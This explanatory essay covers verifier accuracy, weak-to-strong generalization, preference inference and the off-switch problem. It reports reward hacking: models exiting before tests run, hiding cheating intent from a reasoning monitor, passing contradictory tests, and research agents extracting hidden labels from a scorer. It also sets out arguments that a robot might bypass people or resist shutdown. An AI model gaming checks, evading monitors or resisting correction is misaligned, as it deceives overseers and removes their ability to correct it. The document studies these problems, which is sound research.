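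The Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks to train a language model, R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. The model made several attempts at each mathematics problem, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one. Training made the successful attempts more likely. On the 2024 exams of an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training required correct answers but no worked solutions. In other work, a program that checks formal proofs can serve as the test.

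The check covered only final answers, so a lucky guess earned the same reward as a valid solution. DeepSeek accepted this limitation rather than use another neural network to judge the answers, because it feared that the model would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### How good the test has to be

Let *p* be the share of trial answers that are right. The test passes right answers at rate *t* and wrong answers at rate *f*, the false acceptance rate. Out of *N* trials, *Np* answers are right and the test passes *Npt* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) answers are wrong, and it passes *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

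*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If one trial answer in 100 is right and the test accepts every right answer, a false acceptance rate of 1% means that only about half of the accepted answers are right. Reducing the false acceptance rate to 0.1% raises that share to 91%.

| Trial answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, *f* = 10% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
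| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Harder tasks need better tests because fewer of the trial answers are right. If half the trial answers are right, a test can accept about 1% of the wrong ones and 99% of the answers it accepts will still be right. If only one in 1,000 is right, the test can accept only about one in 100,000 of the wrong ones to achieve the same result. The same test can therefore work well on easy tasks and be useless on hard ones.

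A stricter test may be worth using even if it rejects some right answers. Suppose one trial answer in 100 is right, and a test accepts every right answer and 0.1% of wrong ones. About 91% of the answers it accepts are right. If a stricter test accepts only half of the right answers but just 0.01% of wrong ones, that share rises to 98%. The designer then needs about 196 trials for each accepted answer instead of 91, which is reasonable if trials take little effort and mistakes do serious harm.

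Requiring answers to pass a second test helps less if that test shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose each test passes 1% of wrong answers, and half of the wrong answers that pass the first also pass the second. Then 0.5% of wrong answers pass both. If one answer in 100 is right, only 67% of accepted answers will be right.

### Trying again until something passes

The formula also shows why more attempts can't make up for a poor test. If a system keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that this answer is right depends on *p*, *t* and *f*, not on the number of attempts allowed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests.

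Extra attempts can make the results worse when some of the tasks are beyond the model. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each attempt has a 50% chance of being right on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. The test passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the model stops at the first answer that passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
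|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 57 | 5 |
| 100 | 59 | 36 |

Going from one attempt to five nearly doubles the number of right answers. Increasing that to 100 adds about two more right answers and 31 wrong ones, because after five attempts the model has solved nearly all the tasks it can do, and further attempts mostly produce wrong answers that pass the test. Whether five attempts are better than one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but 100 would rarely be worthwhile.

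Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on two sets of programming tasks whose tests covered only some of the possible inputs. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models also had higher false acceptance rates, so no number of attempts would let them match a sufficiently strong model's accuracy on a single try. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the model as well as the test, and a designer can't assume that a rate measured with one model will hold for another.

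### Training against a flawed test

Filtering a system's answers leaves the system unchanged, but training it on the answers that pass the test makes it more likely to produce such answers. This removes only the errors that the test can detect. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, 89% are wrong in ways the test catches, and 1% are wrong in ways it misses. A model trained to copy only the accepted answers would be right 91% of the time. The other 9% would be errors that the test misses, so more rounds of the same training wouldn't remove them.

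The result is worse if cheating passes more often than honest work. Suppose a model starts out making ten honest attempts for every one that uses a trick. The test judges every honest attempt correctly, and 90% of them succeed, but the trick always passes. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows by about 11% per round. The two are equally common after 22 rounds, and after 50 the model uses the trick 95% of the time.

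Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it also occurs when AI systems carry out research. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI described a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to pass the tests without solving the task, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95% of these cases, while a monitor that saw only the first model's actions and outputs caught 60%.

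Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model often kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. This made the monitor less useful, since it had relied on reasoning that training had not penalised.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often fully trained models exploit a faulty test. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass was a false acceptance. On one set of software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time. A false acceptance rate measured on unintentional mistakes would have badly underestimated this risk. Passes became rare when the models could not see the tests.

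A designer can therefore keep a second test out of training and use it only to measure the result. This works best if the second test catches errors that the first one misses, and if she uses it sparingly. If she trains 50 systems and releases the one that scores highest on the second test, she is also selecting for systems that benefit from that test's mistakes.

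## Learning from teachers who make mistakes

For many tasks nobody has a good test, and the designer has only a record of what people did, such as the moves they played or the labels they gave to examples. A model trained to imitate such a record assigns a probability to each thing the person might have done next, and training raises the probability of what the person did. Training doesn't reward the model for being right where the person was wrong, so an imitator might seem unable to do better than the people it copies.

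### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to play chess from written records of games on the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another by players up to 1300, and a third by players up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no rules, ratings or view of the board. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

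The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The gain for the model trained on players up to 1000 was roughly 450 rating points. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage would score about 93% of the available game points on average. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain came from how the models chose a move, which depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives castling a probability of 60% castles 60% of the time. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely move, and near zero the model plays that move almost every time.

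Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator playing at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher. It plays like a randomly chosen teacher at every move, so its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a temperature near zero, the model instead plays the move its teachers would have played most often, which amounts to a vote.

Suppose three players, Ann, Ben and Cara, each know the right move in two of three positions, and each gets a different one wrong.

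| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | wrong | right | right | 2 of 3 |
| Ben | right | wrong | right | 2 of 3 |
| Cara | right | right | wrong | 2 of 3 |
| Model at temperature 1 | right 67% of the time | right 67% of the time | right 67% of the time | 2 of 3 |
| Model playing the likeliest move | right | right | right | 3 of 3 |

Suppose all three players make the same mistake in position 1 and play the other two positions correctly. The model learns to assign the wrong move in position 1 a probability of 100%. It therefore gets two of the three positions right at any temperature, and training on more games by the same players would only reinforce the mistake.

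The model can choose the right move even if most of its teachers don't, as long as their wrong moves are scattered widely enough. Suppose each position has 20 legal moves, only Ann understands position 1, and the other two teachers play it at random. The right move gets an average probability of (1 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 37%, while every other move gets about 3%, so the model will play Ann's move. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and another for a single teacher who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random.

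Real players' mistakes seem to be scattered in this way. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, and different players make different blunders. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random slips, although a 1000 player does resemble a 1500 player who makes them. They also found that the higher-rated group's moves in common positions varied less. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the three groups of players also differed in strength, and most middle-game positions occur too rarely for this variation to be measured. They add that the method removes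 errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

### One weak teacher and a stronger student

A student can also correct a single teacher's persistent errors if it has relevant knowledge of its own. A language model trained on millions of product reviews can probably already distinguish praise from complaint. A few thousand labels, some of them wrong, may be enough to indicate that the designer wants this distinction.

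In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it as the teacher. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers to new examples. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student outperforms the teacher whose labels it learned from.

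They measured the size of the effect by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weakly taught student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student it trains is right 72% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, then the weakly taught student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, and the PGR is 0.6. A student only as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and one that closes the whole gap scores 1.

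PGR measures how well the teaching worked, not how reliable the student is. In the example, even a PGR of 1 would leave 20 wrong answers in every 100. PGR can also be high mainly because the student already performed well before the teaching. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports average scores on five sets of general-knowledge questions. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) scored 52.6% as the teacher. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 86.0% after training on the teacher's labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones, for a PGR of 0.97. But that student had scored 79.4% before this training, which already amounts to a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's starting score. By that measure, training on the teacher's labels recovered 87% of the possible gain.

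Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of up to ten million. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | above 0.2 with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and strongest student |
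| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when student and teacher were close in size | higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | still far from closing the gap |

An extra training term improved results on the language questions by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. It slightly harmed results when the student and teacher were close in size. In chess, a chain of intermediate models helped, each one teaching the next. No remedy worked on every task. The weakest results were on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots to behave as people want.

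The students also copied many of their teachers' errors. Suppose the student in the example above corrects 14 of the teacher's 40 mistakes but misses two questions the teacher got right. It gives the same answer as the teacher on 84 of the 100 questions, and 26 of its 28 errors are copied from the teacher. Burns and colleagues found this kind of agreement on all three types of task, and the rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

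A student is more likely to copy a teacher's errors if they are easy to predict. According to *The Weak-to-Strong Generalization (WTSG) Paper in 60 Seconds*, Burns and colleagues made imitation very easy in one test by adding the teacher's opinion to every question, and the student's advantage over the teacher shrank substantially. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with random ones that no student could predict, the student's performance rose.

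### When the student corrects and when it inherits

Researchers have since tried to work out mathematically when a student will correct its teacher. Many of their results start from an inequality that Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trace to work by Charikar and colleagues in 2024:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual.

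The *misfit* is how far the student's predictions remain from the teacher's after training. If the residual is small, the student beats the teacher by at least about the misfit, so it benefits from not copying the teacher exactly.

In the simplest case, the inequality reduces to Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the student can represent the truth perfectly, and the teacher's error has two perpendicular parts, of sizes 3 and 4. The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16, or 25. If the student can represent only the part of size 3, it will copy only that part. Its squared error is then 9, the misfit is 16, and the residual is zero.

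Because of the residual, disagreement alone doesn't prove improvement, since a student can also differ from its teacher by making new mistakes. Xu and colleagues show that the residual vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of the teachers that could have trained it, which means the student hasn't absorbed the quirks of its own teacher. They prove that a large enough student meets this condition in one simple regression model. Their result also suggests training a student on the averaged labels of several teachers, which is similar to the earlier vote among Ann, Ben and Cara.

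Another way to keep a student from copying errors is to stop its training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a simple neural network whose only weakness as a teacher is its small size. A much larger student first learns the broad patterns in the teacher's labels, then the finer ones, which contain much of the teacher's error. If training never stops, the student eventually reproduces the teacher exactly.

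They also calculate how much early stopping can help in this model. On a scale where a student that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the trained student's error is never lower than the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.1, for example, the student's cannot fall below 0.01. Stopping at the right time achieves an improvement of this order when the patterns that make up the truth are all equally complex. If their complexity varies, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all.

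Finding the right time to stop training is also a practical problem. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with large gaps between the models, students often improved at first and then got worse before seeing every training example once. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy on the correct answers peaked gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, and about 0.10 higher than stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels peaked. Burns and colleagues call this use of correct answers cheating, because a designer who needs a weak teacher wouldn't have them.

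More teacher labels can do as much harm as more training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher even when both have the same capacity and the student trains to completion. In many of the cases they analyse, this happens only with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. The student needs enough examples to learn the truth, but with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. They cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which extra teacher labels eventually eliminated the gain in language models too.

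All these methods work best when a teacher's errors are scattered rather than systematic. In a model of linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates a teacher's noise, which the student can filter out, from features that the teacher lacks. A student trained to match a teacher with missing features has to discard information it could have learned, so the teacher's gaps limit how good the student can get. Systematic error can also come from a misleading pattern in the teacher's training data. A teacher that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in fields may be recognising grass instead. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a correction for such cases, which helps when the less common group (cows on beaches, say) makes up very different shares of the teacher's data and the student's.

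### Choosing a teacher

The most accurate teacher doesn't always produce the most accurate student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The same figures arise if the teacher's squared error has one part of 4 and another of 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, but 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's, if it filters out the smaller part.

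Which of these happens depends on the correct answers, so a designer can't always find out by comparing the models with each other. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, the same two teachers and the same trained students, differing only in which answers are correct. The first teacher's student is better than its teacher in one case and worse in the other, and a designer can't tell which case is real from any amount of unlabelled data. As with the biased scale, comparing the teachers' answers won't expose an error they all make.

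A small number of correct labels can be enough to choose among teachers. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how much remains unresolved about them, rather than on the size of the student. Their proofs cover students that respond linearly to labels, which a fully retrained language model does not, so the exact numbers may not apply to such a model.

A designer can also select the most trustworthy labels from a single teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's answers was right, and kept only the answers that looked most trustworthy. On the general-knowledge questions, about 98% of the labels they kept were correct, and the student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1%, level with its score when trained on correct labels. Training the filter required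 correct labels for similar questions. The filter still worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles.

### AI agents searching for better methods

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to raise PGR. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on examples kept out of training.

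They then gave the same problem to nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, but could not see the correct labels directly. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. The agents did better when each began with a different research direction, but those that didn't still reached almost three times the human score.

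Many of the agents' methods combined the teacher's labels with what the student already knew. One kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the student already grouped similar cases, and scored 0.75. Another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, used the estimates to correct the labels, retrained the student and repeated the process. It scored 0.78. Both methods resemble Burns and colleagues' confidence term because they use the student's knowledge to override some of the teacher's answers.

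To test whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of them to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It had relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

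A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The best-scoring method may therefore still be untested on a model of that size. Wen and colleagues suspect that their method for eliciting the larger model's own preferences was too crude. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

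The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and submitting again, since a rise in PGR meant the new answer was right. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

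Unlimited scoring makes the figure of 0.97 less reliable even without such tricks. Suppose chance differences between training runs give the PGR a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 100 runs of the same method will then score about 0.075 above the average, although it is no better than the others. Wen and colleagues report that agents did select lucky runs, and in one extreme case used the selected model to train the next. They acknowledge that the test data in effect became part of the search. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the methods work, because the agents had developed those methods on another task.

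The comparison with the human researchers is also uneven. The two people tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones and spent 800 hours. The study does show that agents can make rapid progress on this kind of problem when a reliable score is available. Anthropic hopes that such methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no clear score. The designer would then need to know that a method still worked without computing its PGR. Without that score, the designer would have had no sign that one of the methods made the results on code worse.

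### From a small model to a human teacher

A small model teaching a larger one is meant to stand in for a person teaching a system that outperforms people. One difference is that the experimenters had the correct answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, to measure the teacher's accuracy and the student's best possible performance. On a task that nobody can judge, a designer can't measure either one, and so can't tell a PGR of 0.9 from one of 0.1.

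The experiments may also make it too easy to draw out the student's knowledge. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the student had good examples to learn from even if its teacher was poor. No such text exists for tasks beyond human ability, so a system's knowledge of them may be harder to draw out with imperfect labels.

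Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's errors. A large model is unlikely to have learned how a particular small model goes wrong, which may be why the larger students copied fewer errors. But people's misconceptions appear over and over in the human writing that models are trained on. The research group EleutherAI notes that a student could match its training labels better by learning its supervisors' inaccuracies as well as the task.

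As teachers, people have some advantages over small models. A small model labels each example once, whereas people can take more time, consult each other, look things up and vote on the labels. This makes the labels better, except where most of the labellers share a mistake.

Suppose people label 90% of cases correctly, mislabel 6% through random slips, and mislabel the other 4% because of a shared misconception. One student learns to ignore the slips but copies the misconception, so it is right 96% of the time. Another ignores both and is always right. The first agrees with 94% of the human labels and the second with only 90%, so a designer who compares them with those labels would choose the first. Training that rewards agreement with the labels would favour it too.

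## Working out what people want from mistaken instructions

A student can average out its teachers' scattered errors and become more competent than they are. People's instructions contain mistakes too, and a system that corrected those mistakes might serve its makers' purposes better than one that followed the instructions exactly. A program from around 1970, "Do What I Mean", did this on a small scale, fixing programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended.

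### A robot that does not always obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. Each action has features, such as the price and speed of a train, and the person gives each feature a weight. The weighted sum is the action's value to her. Only she knows the weights.

The person giving orders makes random mistakes, and serious ones are rarer than minor ones. She orders an action of value *Q* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where a larger β makes her orders more random. When she chooses between two actions, she orders the better one 73% of the time if their values differ by β, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3β.

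The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that its estimate ranks highest, even if she ordered a different one. Researchers call inferring goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Because the same weights lie behind every order, the train she chose yesterday can help the robot spot a mistake in her choice of flight today.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model of the person is right. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. It does strictly better if the person ever makes mistakes. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is right. The noisier the person's orders, the more the robot eventually gains, but the longer it takes to learn.

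In the simplest case, a traveller prefers either window or aisle seats, and her booking assistant starts with no idea which. Each order independently has an 80% chance of naming the seat she prefers. She orders a window seat nine times and then an aisle seat. Each window order multiplies the odds that she prefers windows by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the aisle order divides them by 4. The odds are then 4⁸, or about 65,000, to 1, so the assistant books a window seat despite her latest order. An assistant that always obeys books the seat she prefers 80% of the time, while one that follows the majority of nine orders does so 98% of the time.

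But perhaps she has hurt her knee and wants the aisle this once. Let *q* be the chance of such a change. The chance that she wants the aisle and orders it is 0.8*q*, and the chance that she wants the window but orders the aisle by mistake is 0.2(1 − *q*). The assistant should therefore obey if *q* is above 20%, which is her usual error rate. An assistant that didn't allow for injuries would keep booking windows until she had ordered the aisle nine times, as often as she had ordered the window.

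### When the robot's picture of the person is wrong

Misjudging how often she errs may do little harm. If the assistant thought she was right only 60% of the time, the odds would fall to about 26 to 1, but it would still book the window. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that picks the weights that make her orders most probable acts the same whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β scales all the weights equally. A robot that also has prior expectations about the weights may act differently if β is wrong, because β affects how far her orders can outweigh those expectations.

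Misjudging what she cares about is more serious. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage. Robots that ignored relevant features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

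They also suggest a way to detect missing features. Suppose the traveller likes low prices and short journeys, but orders a train that is slower and more expensive than another. No weighting of price and speed makes that train the best choice. One such order may be a mistake, but several suggest that she cares about something else, such as the view. In their test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking how many it could explain, and kept obeying if it could explain too few. This improved results when features were missing, and made them no worse after the trial period when none were.

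The check catches only orders that the robot can't explain, so it misses a wrong explanation that fits the orders. The method also assumes that the person giving the orders is more likely to order a better action than a worse one.

### One record, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot justify that assumption. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which represents what she values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The traveller's nine window orders and one aisle order have at least three explanations.

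| What she values | How she orders | Best booking |
|---|---|---|
| Window seats | Names the seat she wants 90% of the time | Window |
| Aisle seats | Names the seat she doesn't want 90% of the time | Aisle |
| Neither | Names windows 90% of the time, out of habit | Whichever is cheaper |

All three give the record the same probability, and a million more orders wouldn't change that. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that makes no further assumptions can't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

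Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing a person's values and making her always choose against them adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity hardly distinguishes someone who wants window seats from someone who wants aisle seats and always chooses wrongly. The explanation that she picks window seats out of habit is also short, because it copies her behaviour without specifying any values.

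They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than these. It would have to include, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest one available. The problem of reversed values remains even if the conjecture is wrong.

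Ordinary biases can be just as hard to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a user who learns by trial which option works best. If she overlooks a quarter of all successes, an option that works 80% of the time seems to her to work 60% of the time. She then makes the same choices as an unbiased user whose options really are that much worse, so an observer can't tell the two users apart, however many choices they see.

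Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can sometimes expose a different bias, in which the user explains away the failures of a product she already trusts. If the observer makes the product fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it, while the biased user keeps choosing it. This test doesn't work on the user who overlooks successes, because she sees failures accurately.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

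People work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others value and how they go wrong, and hope that a small set of these assumptions would let a system infer the rest from behaviour.

A model of human error is one such assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which modelling people's irrationality gave better estimates of their goals than treating them as perfectly rational. Mistakes can even be informative. In Milli and colleagues' model, how often a person orders the better of two actions shows how much more she values it, and a person who never erred would reveal only which action she preferred. But a wrong model of error can mislead. An observer who assumes that smokers choose well will conclude that a man who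 keeps failing to quit doesn't want to.

The assistant could also ask the traveller which seat she likes. Her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, so the assistant must assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions. Asking is still worthwhile if her answers and instructions go wrong for different reasons. For example, she might make a mistake in a hurried instruction but not in an answer she has thought about.

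When an observer already knows what a person wants, the person's choices can reveal what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving and wants to win the game. The paper also cites findings that some predictions hold under every explanation that fits the data, so an observer needn't always choose one explanation. It is less clear how far knowledge from one setting carries over to another, since a player's misjudgements on court may have little in common with their mistakes in choosing a pension.

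### The off switch

Since any of these assumptions may be wrong, people will want to be able to stop the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot designed to serve a person's preferences would let her switch it off. The robot is unsure whether an action would help or harm her. It can act at once, bypassing her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

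If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. But it can be worse if she makes mistakes. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
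| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the robot is 99% confident that an action is good, it does better to bypass a person who errs 10% of the time, because she would lose more by stopping good actions than she would save by stopping bad ones. Bypassing her becomes the better choice at about 95% confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but it would then achieve less.

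The same reasoning can apply to adults. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, which they call the "darker side" of the case for disobedience.

A robot's reason to wait also weakens as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI, argues that this can lead the robot to resist shutdown long before it has finished learning. Suppose the robot has narrowed people's goal to two possibilities, and a compromise between them would achieve 50% of what is possible under the right one. If the robot shuts down, people who know their goal will achieve 70%, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the robot could achieve 95% by resisting shutdown and studying people until it knows the goal.

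Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation, since in their game the robot learns only from the person's decision about the switch. Making the uncertainty permanent wouldn't help, because a robot that expected to learn nothing more would pursue the average of the remaining goals as if that average were certain.

Resisting shutdown prevents only mistaken shutdowns if the robot has learned the right goal, but a robot whose model excludes the right goal will resist correction while pursuing a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell said that a robot would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start, and that a robot whose learned goal fell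 0.1% short of the possible value would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that the robot only had to judge that further evidence wasn't worth gathering, even if it wasn't certain of its goal. He believed that every learning rule anyone can now state would leave the robot far from human values by the time it made that judgment.

In Milli and colleagues' small-scale simulations, a robot can get stuck because it can't learn the weight of a feature it doesn't represent, however many orders it receives. Even a robot that considered every possible goal would still need the right assumption about how people err. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky's claim about every learning rule, but it does mean that a designer who wants to be able to correct a robot can't rely on the robot's uncertainty alone.

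### What would count as the right aim

A traveller can look at her ticket and say whether it is what she wanted. But on larger questions, such as how a hospital should divide its budget, people's first reactions may contain the same mistakes as their instructions, so a checker needs some other standard.

One candidate for what people want is what they would judge after reflection. The philosopher John Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the result of adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* would aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Armstrong and Mindermann object that philosophical proposals of this kind remain vague and disputed. They also cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument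 for one side, so the outcome of reflection may depend on which arguments people hear. Arbital is sympathetic to Yudkowsky's proposal but acknowledges that it doesn't look like something anyone could write as a simple algorithm.

Another candidate is agreement between people with different moral views. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that such people could all endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true morality. This avoids settling old disputes, but people who disagree about other things can share an error. Many moral traditions tolerated slavery for centuries, so a system that also tolerated it would have passed a check against their agreement.

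There may also be no independent standard. David Hume held that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this. In 1977, J. L. Mackie went further and denied that objective values exist. Even one person may not have a consistent set of goals, according to Astral Codex Ten, since their "best self" may want something different from their actual self.

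People plainly recognise some of their own mistakes, which is a difficulty for this position. Someone who booked the 7 p.m. train instead of the 7 a.m. one can see the error without a moral theory, and a checker can test a system on cases like that. Where people still disagree after reflection, the checker can report which assumptions the system relied on, but has no agreed basis for marking its answer right or wrong.

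## Testing the finished system

If people agree on what counts as a failure, a checker can run a system many times and count its failures without knowing how it works. The count puts an upper limit on the failure rate. How low that limit goes depends on how many trials she can run and on whether they resemble the system's real work.

### What a clean record shows

If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* equals −ln(0.05), or 2.996. A system with a failure rate above about 3/*n* would therefore pass all *n* trials less than 5% of the time. This gives the *rule of three*: after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

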